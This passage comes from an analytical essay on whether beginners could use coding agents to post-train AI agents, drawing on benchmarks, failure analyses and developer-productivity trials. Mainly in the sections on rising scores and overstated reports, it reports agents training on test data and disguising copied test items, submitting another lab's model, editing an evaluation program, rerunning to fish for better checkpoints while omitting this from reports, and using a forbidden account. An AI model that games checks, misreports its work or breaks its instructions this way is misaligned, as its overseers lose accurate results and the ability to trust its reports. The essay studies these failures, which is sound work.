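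Supervised methods produced the best final model on every task except ALFWorld, where the winning run still started with SFT. The fixed budget favors SFT, because an agent that spends half its time getting an RL system to run has little time left for training.

### Results with late-2026 driver models

The models that drive coding agents have improved since then. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark from a team at Carnegie Mellon and several companies, gave coding agents a harder task. Each agent had 12 hours on four of Nvidia's GB300 chips to make GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, better at software work in a terminal. The agent had to build multi-turn RL from a minimal framework, with no internet access. The rules forbade SFT and distillation, so the agent could not use the ALFWorld recipe.

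Zhou and colleagues supplied 655 training tasks, each with a program that checks the result, and a component that runs the model's commands in sandboxes. They scored the trained model on 73 similar tasks and on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent repairs real software projects. The score is the average of the two success rates. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 38.4% before training. A recipe that human experts had published for Miles, an RL library, raised its score to 53.9% on the same chips in the same time. The table gives the scores of the models that coding agents trained.

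| Driver model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.3 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.7 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.2 | 41.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.2 | 18.2 |

The three commercial drivers matched the human recipe, with gaps of 0.6 to 2.1 points that are too small to distinguish from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the model that Opus 5.5 trained solved 45 tasks, compared with 42 for the model trained with the human recipe and 33 for the untrained model. No open-weight driver produced a gain larger than noise, and MiniMax M3 in Codex made the model much worse. Calls to the driver model cost $10.86 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $61.51 for Opus 5.5, not counting GPUs.

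The strongest coding agents now have much of an RL engineer's skill, as the Opus 5.5 run shows. Opus 5.5 generated rollouts on three chips and trained on the fourth. It updated only about 1.5 billion of the weights, so it could send the changes to the server in 0.8 seconds. It gave each task four tries and added four more only if some had succeeded and others had failed. It kept 56 tasks out of training to compare versions of the model, and submitted the version from update 98 rather than the last one, from update 111. GPT-6.1 Sol used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

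Most of the weaker runs also produced a system that ran, but the model hardly learned anything. One cause was rounding. Many models store weights in BF16, a compact number format in which a weight of about 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. A typical RL update is closer to 0.000001, so adding it leaves the stored weight unchanged. The three leading agents avoided this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights or by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Kimi K3 in Claude Code restarted every round from a BF16 copy and lost nearly all its progress. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex submitted its model after a single update, and its export program left out part of what the model had learned. MiniMax M3 in Codex counted 26 cancelled tries as failures, the same error as giving a crashed container a score of zero.

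These results support a stronger claim than the ones from April, that a coding agent with a top commercial driver can build working agentic RL without help from the internet. However, the paper's significance tests compare the finished models task by task, so they don't show whether Opus 5.5 would succeed on a second attempt. Experts also supplied the tasks and the programs that check them, and mistakes in those parts produce no error message. GLM-4.7-Flash was already an agent that could repair a third of the software projects before RL improved it. The ALFWorld run started with a model that could hardly play, so it is closer to the case that worries supporters of a tool-only regime, but ALFWorld is a narrow game.

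### When imitation is enough

If SFT outperforms RL on most tasks, a novice may not need RL. They could record a capable agent doing the job many times and train a smaller model to imitate the recordings. The coding agent would then have to write little more code than it did in PostTrainBench.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that early in training, models gain more from imitating examples through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than from RL. *TRACE* (2026) reports on training models to find the cause of a fault by querying several tables of noisy data. Applying RL directly to the base model gave lower accuracy than SFT alone, even though the RL model made more tool calls, about 16 per case. Applying RL after SFT raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and added about one call per case. A beginner who stopped after SFT would have done better than one who went straight to RL, but would have missed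 the further gain from combining them.

Another task from Zhou and colleagues gives a similar result for ordinary questions in mathematics, coding and science. Coding agents had 12 hours to prepare a small base model, and then every model went through the same five hours of GRPO. The model scored 9.5% after RL with no preparation and 17.5% with a published human recipe. Opus 5.5 reached 31.9%, mainly by training the model on worked solutions with verified answers, in the format the tests required. The RL stage was short and mostly taught the model how to format its answers, so a longer one might have contributed more.

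Imitation needs a good teacher, though. Of the 5,120 teacher games in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, only 2,375 ended in a win, so a model that copied that teacher would win fewer than half its games. One can train on the wins alone, but that skews the data towards easy games. RL can make the model better than its teacher because the reward depends on winning rather than on copying the teacher.

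Long tasks are also hard to learn by imitation. Recordings of a competent agent mostly show situations that competent agents get into, so a model that makes a mistake may land in a situation that no recording covers. If it chose correctly at 98% of steps and could never undo an error, it would complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Real agents can often recover, but they have to learn how, either from recordings that include recoveries or from their own failures during RL.

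RL can also build skills that carry over to other work. In the company environment from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), one pass of GRPO through the training tasks raised the large open-weight model GLM 4.6 from 25.37% to 36.76% on tasks kept out of training. The model also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. The developers attribute this partly to scoring rubrics written by experts, and a novice would need a substitute for those.

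RL can't make up for a weak starting model. *AgentWorld* trained Qwen3-4B to fix software bugs through the Codex scaffold, using four RL methods. The success rate rose from 5% to between 13% and 16%, and GRPO did best. The researchers had a working RL system and eight accelerator chips, but the trained model would still be useless as a programmer's assistant. The same methods did bring substantial gains on ALFWorld. A novice who wants a good coding agent will likely gain more from downloading a stronger model than from choosing between SFT and RL.

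Imitation is probably enough when a stronger agent can already do the job, the job is either short or made up of situations that repeat, and the novice would accept an agent somewhat worse than the teacher. An archive assistant might well meet all these conditions. A strong commercial model could search the archive a few thousand times, and the novice could keep the searches that ended in the right answer. Imitation falls short when no available agent does the job well or when small gains in reliability matter. Under a tool-only regime, new models might be poor teachers by design, but people could still use recordings from capable agents that are already public.

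### What libraries take over

Zhou and colleagues had their coding agents build the RL system to test whether they could. A beginner doesn't need to build one, because their coding agent can download Miles, PrimeRL or rLLM, which already move weights between server and trainer correctly. Coding agents that failed to build RL from a minimal framework might manage to configure one of these.

The shortest way to train a model with rLLM takes three commands, which select a model provider, test the model and train it with RL. The developers advertise this as needing no code. The library includes more than 60 benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, and one setting switches training between the user's own GPUs and an outside service. The three commands work for tasks that are already packaged. For a new task, the user has to write a function that runs the agent and a way to score it, and a coding agent can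 draft both.

Agnostics, an RL system for teaching models less common programming languages, leaves the user little code to write. Normally, each new language would need its own tests and a program to check the answers. Agnostics checks only what a program prints for a given input, so the same problems and checker work for every language. To add a language such as Fortran or Lua, the user writes a few lines of configuration specifying how to compile and run its programs. This is simpler than agentic RL because the model writes one program and gets one score, but the same approach works for any task that can be judged by its result.

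Configuration still takes some judgment. To run the Miles recipe on their own chips, Zhou and colleagues had to swap the scaffold, double the amount of text the agent could read, switch off one part of the training objective and spread the work over four chips instead of eight. A coding agent can make all of these changes, but somebody has to realise they are needed, and a run with the wrong text limit would simply produce a worse model.

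Libraries help least with the scoring rule, but there are some shortcuts. In *TRACE*, the researchers could not easily obtain real faults with known causes, so they built a simulator and planted faults in it, which gave them the correct answers. A novice could do something similar with the newspaper archive by having a model pick an article, write a question that the article answers, and store the answer as the key. Some of those questions would be ambiguous, and others would have different answers in later issues. For example, if the ferry stopped in 1931, resumed in 1934 and stopped for good in 1958, a key based on a 1931 article could give 1931 as the year the service ended. It would then mark 1958 wrong, and RL would train the model to answer 1931.

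## What do coding agents get wrong, and would a beginner notice?

How much a beginner needs an engineer depends on which mistakes coding agents make and what a person must know to notice them. Some mistakes stop the program at once or leave a score so low that anyone would ask what happened. But if an answer key wrongly gives 1931 as the year a ferry service ended, training still finishes, the reward rises, and the model learns the wrong answer.

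### Crashes

The largest body of evidence comes from *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. The runs cover 20 pairings of a driver model with Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Lim and colleagues counted a training experiment only when a command began to change the target model's weights. By that count, the agents ran 5,111 experiments, almost four per run, and they tested their models about 14 times per run. They repaired faults in data, settings and code, and improved on the base models in all seven tests. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents carry out a training plan reliably.

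By their own count, all 5,111 experiments come from 900 runs, so no training started in the other 438, about a third. Many of the driver models in this collection were weak. Rank and colleagues saw many runs with Qwen3 Max end within three hours without usable weights. Gao and colleagues found the same divide between drivers in the logs they examined. With the AutoTrainess workflows, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B completed at least one training job in only 10 of 28 settings, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in all 28. A beginner would notice this kind of failure because there is no trained model at the end, and could fix it by paying for a better driver.

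Crashes are a minor problem when a strong model runs the agent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 carry out two research projects, giving them six days, $3,000 of model credits and rented GPUs. In one project, four rented machines kept restarting because a system folder was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers patched by hand. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

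### Low scores with simple causes

Some faults ruin the result without stopping the job. The most common one in a sample of 100 runs that Gao and colleagues checked was a wrong end-of-text setting. A base model marks the end of a document with a special token, and a chat model usually marks the end of its turn with a different one. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the new token, but the software that runs the model stops only at the token named in a settings file. If the agent doesn't update that file, the archive assistant may answer "1958" and then keep writing, perhaps inventing and answering a second question. A scoring program that reads the last number will then mark the correct answer wrong.

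This happened in 23 of the 100 runs, even though the agents were already working with written workflows. When Gao and colleagues added a warning about it, the number fell only to 14. In another 22 runs, machine-written text made up more than 90% of the training data, and advice against this reduced the number to 18 runs. Gao and colleagues excluded runs with such faults from the examples they used to train their own driver model. The questions about the newspaper archive would also be machine-written, so somebody would have to read a sample of them.

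A limit on the length of answers can cause a similar problem. In one of the runs that Lim and colleagues describe, Claude Code with GLM-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. One version of the model solved one of the 30 test problems and another solved two, because a settings file cut off every answer after 2,048 tokens. Once the agent corrected the limit, each version solved seven. The training had worked, and the low scores came from the way the agent ran the test.

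A beginner who read ten of the model's answers would notice both faults, because anyone would find it odd for text to run on after a right answer or for an explanation to stop mid-sentence. They wouldn't need to know the name of the setting, since a coding agent can find it from a description of the symptom. They would need to be in the habit of reading answers, though, and a score on the screen does little to encourage that.

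Other low scores are noticeable only when compared with something else. Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 13 training jobs to improve Qwen3-4B at school mathematics and submitted a model that solved 46.7% of 150 problems, compared with 50.7% before training. That difference is within chance, but the 13 jobs had produced no measurable improvement, and a user who had never tested the starting model would not have known. In a run by Claude Fable 5, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, improved steadily. The trained model then solved 2% of the full test, while the base model had solved 16% of a 50-problem sample. A beginner watching the loss would have thought the training was going well.

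### Staying with the first method

A training method can also be the wrong one for the task, and then no repair helps much. Lim and colleagues separate the choice of method from its execution. In their scheme, a strategy has three parts: the training algorithm, the source of the data, and the order of the stages, such as SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. Execution covers the rest, including bug fixes, the format of the data and the size of each update. For a run that never changes its strategy, they split the distance to the best possible score into two parts:

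V\* − V(run) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(run)]

Here V(run) is the best score the run reached, s₁ is its starting strategy, V\*(s₁) is the best score that strategy could reach with perfect execution, and V\* is the best score any strategy could reach. The first bracket is the strategy-level gap and the second is the execution-level gap. Suppose SFT could take the archive assistant to 55% at best, RL could take it to 70%, and an SFT run ended at 50%. Better tuning could recover five of the missing 20 points, but recovering the other 15 would require changing the method.

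Coding agents almost never change their training strategy. Lim and colleagues compared each training experiment with the next one in the same run and found a change of strategy in 74 of 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. The agent changed the algorithm in 35 of these, the data source in 38, and the order of stages in one. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the logs show where the data came from in only 1,401 pairs. Even among those, the data source changed in only 2.7%. On competition mathematics, where most scores stayed close to zero and an engineer would have tried something else, the rate of strategy changes rose to 10.6% in Claude Code and was lower in the other two scaffolds.

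The starting method depended on the agent and hardly at all on the task. In the runs where Lim and colleagues could identify the first strategy, Claude Code began with SFT on all the model's weights 71.9% of the time, while Codex began with a lighter kind of SFT, such as LoRA, 89.5% of the time. This difference held in all 28 combinations of test and base model. A beginner who picks one of these agents has therefore more or less chosen a training method without knowing it. The choice between SFT and RL matters more than the choice between two kinds of SFT, but most agents didn't consider RL. In the runs of Rank and colleagues, only agents driven by Claude models used it, always after SFT, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of tasks.

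The agents may have lacked experience. Lim and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ten hours on four GPUs to train Qwen3-1.7B for school mathematics, Python functions or competition mathematics. They ran each set-up three times and took an unweighted average of the three test scores. The base model averaged 5.44% and the official model 62.83%. Opus 4.6 working alone averaged 33.34%, which closed 48.6% of the gap between the two.

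They then gave the same agent three aids. The first was a journal where it could look up its earlier plans, results and lessons. The second was a set of short guides condensed from 908 documents from popular training libraries. The third was an evaluator, a second copy of the agent that tested models on request and recommended changes. With all three, the average rose to 48.55%, closing 75.1% of the gap. The evaluator contributed most. Removing it lowered the share of the gap closed to 56.8%, while removing either of the other aids alone lowered it to about 66%.

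However, the agent kept to its strategy. Lim and colleagues examined one run for each test and checked which of the evaluator's recommendations the agent followed. It adopted all 22 that concerned execution and none of the 21 that concerned strategy. On Python functions, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of its 14 reviews and at one point advised the agent to abandon SFT. The agent wrote programs for RL but never launched them, and trained 14 versions of the model with SFT. On competition mathematics, the agent was using RL and ignored three recommendations to begin with SFT, so a preference for SFT can't be the whole explanation. The figure of 21 exaggerates the evidence, because it counts a recommendation each time it came up in a review, so the refusals may amount to only a few separate decisions.

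Using more tokens didn't help either. The agent with the aids used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On competition mathematics, it used about 14 million more tokens and solved one more problem, a difference that could easily be luck.

### Who would tell the agent to switch?

A person can choose the training method instead. For each test, Lim and colleagues restarted one finished run from a point partway through and gave the agent a single instruction to switch to a method they named. The agent had only the time left at that point in the original run. On school mathematics, the original run continued with SFT and scored 47.76%, while the redirected run used GRPO with a reward for the right number and scored 65.20%. On Python functions, the score rose from 52.0% to 62.8%. On competition mathematics, it rose from none to two of 30 problems, which is weak evidence.

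These gains look smaller compared with the agent's other runs. With the same aids and no instruction, it averaged 77.3% on school mathematics and 62.8% on Python functions. The instruction improved two poor runs, and only one of them reached the usual level. Lim and colleagues also chose the moment and the new method after they knew how each run had ended, which a user in the middle of a run can't know. Their result shows, as they say, that the agent could have taken a better approach, but it doesn't show that a person would have spotted it in time.

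A beginner might type "reconsider your approach". Lim and colleagues tried this from the same three starting points without naming an alternative, and each time the agent kept using SFT and made small adjustments. It scored 48.0% on a sample of the school mathematics problems, 31.7% on Python functions and one of 30 on competition mathematics. These scores were no better than those of the original runs, and the Python score was much worse. The instruction worked only when it named the new method. To name it, a person had to know that a model which already answers in the right format is ready for RL, and that a program can easily check the answers in these tests.

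That knowledge doesn't have to come from the user. In the run on Python functions, the evaluator's reviews had mentioned RL 11 times, so a novice who read them and insisted on the advice could have given much the same instruction. Nobody has tested whether novices would do this. Software may also be able to make agents consider switching approaches. The planning agent in *TrainExplorer* is one way to do this, and Lim and colleagues suggest making agents choose between "continue" and "switch" after every evaluation.

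Following every suggestion to switch would be a mistake, though. In the 16 runs where an agent changed its training algorithm without help, 15 of the 35 changes were returns to SFT. After one agent switched to DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, its internal measure of progress rose from 0.713 to 0.727, while its score on a separate test of the writing fell from 0.539 to 0.478. An engineer would trust the separate test, but a beginner might well ask the agent which number matters.

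When a person reviews the agent's work also matters. In another trial, a reviewer approved the plan before training and required the agent to spend most of its budget on RL. The agent did so and reached its best score within the first few training jobs, then spent the remaining hours adjusting settings, including some it had already recorded as failures in its journal. A novice who approves a good plan in the evening and goes to bed may find that the agent stopped making progress early in the night.

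A beginner also has to recognise that a score is low. PostTrainBench provides the official model's score for comparison, but the newspaper archive has no comparison score. If the assistant answers 50% of the questions correctly, that may be close to the best possible score or far below it. The beginner can check by having a strong commercial model answer the same questions with the same search tool. If it gets 85%, the questions are answerable and the problem is the small model, its training or both. This check takes no knowledge of machine learning and costs little.

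### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

People have little reason to check a run that scored well, even if the agent cheated. In the larger set of agents that Rank and colleagues tested for the March paper, the judge that checks runs for cheating raised 23 flags across five agents. The most direct method was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a program that was supposed to create new examples, and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot.

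Opus 4.6 was the best agent in that study, but the judge also flagged it most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from its 12 attempts at the Python functions test. Resetting flagged runs to the base model's score probably explains part of its poor average on that test. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, so a driver model doesn't have to cheat to do well.

The agents' instructions prohibited training on test data, and the agents often mentioned this rule in their reasoning. Some of the contamination still looks accidental. The public copy of the function-calling test has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them. Opus 4.6 downloaded a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from the Python test. A person would need to know the history of these data sets to notice the problem.

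The same thing could easily happen with the newspaper archive. If the coding agent writes all the questions and then splits them at random, one article may yield "When did the ferry stop running?" for training and "In what year did the ferry service end?" for the test. A search for duplicates won't catch this because the wording differs, but the model can score well by remembering the answer. Splitting the articles before anyone writes questions prevents this. Beginners can also write 50 questions of their own and keep them off the computer where the agent works. If the model does much worse on those than on the agent's test, something is wrong.

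One agent in the study, Kimi K2.5, failed several times to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, so it submitted Alibaba's finished version and explained why in a note in its program. The submission scored well because Alibaba's model was good. A beginner who only wanted a working assistant might not mind, but one who believed the training had worked would misjudge what the next training job could do. Anyone who opened the program could have read the note, and a second coding agent asked where the submitted weights came from would probably have found it.

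Agents also break rules in ways that don't affect the score. Rank and colleagues told GPT-5.1 Codex Max not to use an OpenAI account for anything except grading. The model repeated the ban in its reasoning after about two and a half hours, but after seven hours and several failed attempts, it used the account to generate training data. By then the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could see. For a private user, a lapse like this could mean an unexpected bill. In one project run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files. A beginner who then published the project would let strangers use the account.

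Stronger driver models have not removed the problem. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their trials because, in preliminary runs, the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data. They give no rates, so this doesn't establish that newer models cheat more often. Their notes on six Fable 5 runs do include changes to the official evaluation program. In one run, the agent's own test showed four of 30 competition problems solved, while the official program counted none. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on shortening the training of a small image classifier. Fable 5 ranked first for both speed and gaming the task.

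An agent can also produce a false success without breaking any rule, because of the way people usually set up RL. According to the post *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, most public GRPO projects use one function to find the answer in the model's text, compute the reward and report the accuracy. (RLVR is RL in which a program can verify the answer.) Any flaw in that function therefore affects both training and testing. In an extreme example from the post, the reward counted only the format of the answer. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 43.8% to 100%, while the share of correct ones fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. That run would look perfect on a chart of the reward, so somebody has to count the correct answers with a separate program or by hand to catch the problem.

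### Reports that overstate the work

Users who can't read code depend on the agent's summary of what it did. Two 2026 tests examined such summaries on tasks with no known solution.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method, unseen by either model, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of that improvement, but its method slowed training, and in equal time it reached 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

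Both agents reported better results than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, although they recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Repeating runs inflates the score because training results vary by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about three points too high. The report then shows a three-point gain with a detailed explanation of the new method. To discover that the gain is luck, the user has to ask how many runs there were, or train the winning version again and see whether the gain returns.

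The reports also presented old ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the human method, got the best score among the models by rebuilding part of that method, but it still did not match the human result. Its report never mentioned the source. A beginner needs honest numbers much more than new ideas, and Owen and Bye concluded that a person has to check every result. *Into the Unknown (2026)*, a benchmark of agents on open research problems, similarly warns that a paper can seem sound even though nobody ran its experiments as described.

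The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied behaved better but showed equally poor judgment. In two projects, the agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small tests, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had 110 hours left when it abandoned its last approach, and both finished with more than half their credits unspent. Their automatic reviewer rejected every draft, and they responded mainly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex went much the same way, which suggests that the lock-in Lim and colleagues found isn't limited to Opus 4.6 or PostTrainBench.

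These agents did not exaggerate their results. They withdrew claims that failed, and the main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents misreported results, because its instructions told it to check their work. The difference from Epoch AI's test may come from the goal, since Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper, while Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat. A beginner's project usually has a number to raise, so the temptation to exaggerate is closer to the one in Epoch AI's test. But a beginner can easily copy the instruction to check the work.

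Agents do far better when known methods are enough and a program checks the score. A novice who wants an archive assistant doesn't need a new method, so these failures don't show that agents need an expert to train models. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 by combining ideas similar to published ones. That closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

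### What a beginner could see

The table sorts the errors by how they show themselves and lists what a person needs in order to notice them.

| Error | How it shows | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file, software conflict, too little memory | Crash | Nothing, since the agent reads the message |
| Job too long for the time available | Not at all until time runs out | Comparing the progress display with the clock |
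| Wrong end-of-text setting or answer limit | Low score | Reading ten answers |
| Too little training data, or poor machine-written data | Low score | Reading a sample of the data and knowing roughly how much is normal |
| Training that achieves nothing | Low score, if there is something to compare it with | Testing the starting model first |
| Staying with an unsuitable method | Low score that stops rising | Knowing that another method exists |
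| Training on test questions | High score | Private questions that the agent never sees |
| Submitting somebody else's model | High score | Asking where the weights came from |
| Reward for the wrong thing | Rising reward | Counting right answers separately |
| Best of many identical runs | Small gain | Asking for every result and repeating the winner |
| Broken rule, exposed password | Not at all | Reading the log, the files and the bill |

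Most of the checks in the right-hand column need no programming or mathematics, only care and some suspicion. The exceptions are recognising an unsuitable method and knowing how much data is normal. But a beginner has no reason to make a check until they know that kind of error can happen, and an agent that has made the error seldom points it out.

A novice can ask a second coding agent to do some of this checking, as Rank and colleagues did with their judge. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models. A checker that misses one problem in five is a great help to someone who would otherwise miss most of them. But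 the novice still has to take its report on trust, and the checker can't tell whether the answer key has the right year for the ferry unless somebody asks it to read the later issues.

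## Do studies of professional developers tell us anything about beginners?

The evidence so far concerns coding agents that worked alone or with an occasional instruction. Most of the careful research on what people achieve with these agents has studied experienced programmers, and it usually measures how much time they save. But a beginner might not have been able to do the work at all without an agent.

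### Two meanings of uplift

Uplift can mean speed-up, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. It can also mean success uplift, which is how much AI changes a person's chance of finishing the task within a budget of time and money. The table uses invented figures for three people who each have 100 hours to train the newspaper archive assistant.

| Person | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up | Chance of finishing in 100 hours, without and with AI |
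|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 40 | 20 | 2 | 100%, 100% |
| Web developer | 150 | 75 | 2 | 0%, 100% |
| Retired teacher who has never programmed | Never finishes | 60, in three tries out of ten | Undefined | 0%, 30% |

The engineer and the web developer get the same speed-up, but only the web developer's outcome depends on AI. The teacher's speed-up can't be calculated, because there is no time without AI to divide by the 60 hours with it. Using the time it would take to learn machine learning first would give a speed-up of 17 for a guess of 1,000 hours and 50 for a guess of 3,000, so the answer would depend almost entirely on the guess.

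Success uplift is the most important measure for a tool-only regime because it determines how many people could train an agent. A speed-up increases that number only if it helps people who would otherwise have run out of time. Average completion times can also mislead because they can omit failures. The teacher's 60 hours, for example, doesn't include the seven failed attempts.

### What METR's trials found

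*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In one, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That result is now out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than current agents.

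The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). These are speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of the developers and tasks missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

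A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42.4, or 47%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial finds a saving of 4%. METR's researchers think the bias in their own study is smaller, since the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, but they think their estimate is probably a lower bound.

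The tasks that developers did submit had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran an agent while working on something else struggled to say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), put the speed-up at 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The data show differences between tasks, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

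The missing tasks are also the ones most like a beginner's. A developer who refuses to do a 20-hour job without AI is in much the same position as a beginner facing it, and a trial that requires people to work without AI will tend to lose both.

### Work that people would not have done without AI

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) describes three measures that differ as a result. Uplift on old tasks is the speed-up on the work people did before they had AI, and uplift on new tasks is the speed-up on the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is the increase in how much their work is worth, and under simple assumptions it lies between the other two.

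In METR's example, an engineer splits eight hours evenly between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Each document or pull request takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for a pull request. The old workload of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload of four documents and eight pull requests takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without, an uplift of 50%. If the value of the work is the square root of (documents × pull requests), it rises 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

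The gap between the measures grows quickly as a task gets harder to do by hand. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. If it takes 100 hours without AI, the gains are factors of about 2, 10 and 50. A beginner who could never have trained a model falls outside this scale, because training isn't one of their old tasks, and no amount of time without AI would have been enough to do it as a new one.

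METR's researchers call a job a "Cadillac task" if somebody does it only because AI has made it easy and it adds little value. They rightly discount such tasks when they estimate productivity. The discount should not apply when counting who could train an agent, because someone who converts a tool-like model into an agent out of idle curiosity is still able to do it.

Amy Deng of METR tried to measure how much time AI saves without asking anyone to work without it. The data were 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across people, and it was highest for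 someone who usually had more than two agents running at once.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases that also had human estimates, the language model's estimates were longer. Staff also spend time on work other than coding. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, work they would not have done without AI made up 47% of the estimated time to do everything by hand.

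Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. On 8% of the days a contributor worked in the second quarter of 2026, their changes would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls this an upper bound. The method might still be useful for studying beginners, because it compares the output with an engineer's time, not the user's own. It could estimate how many hours of engineering a beginner got from an agent, but not whether the project worked.

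### How far to trust what people report

Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. They misjudged its effect even though they knew their projects well and had just done the work.

METR still turned to a survey because trials had become hard to run. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the wording. Task substitution would produce such a gap. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

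METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The researchers also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could find public work from two of them, and it did not support either person's claim. Only about 2% of the people they emailed replied. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, so the survey contains hardly any beginners.

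### The estimate for researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what that might mean for research. The simplest version of the model is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is all the other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, O stays the same and C rises eightfold, output rises by √8, or about 2.83 times. Other assumptions about how well code can substitute for the rest of the work gave similar figures. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

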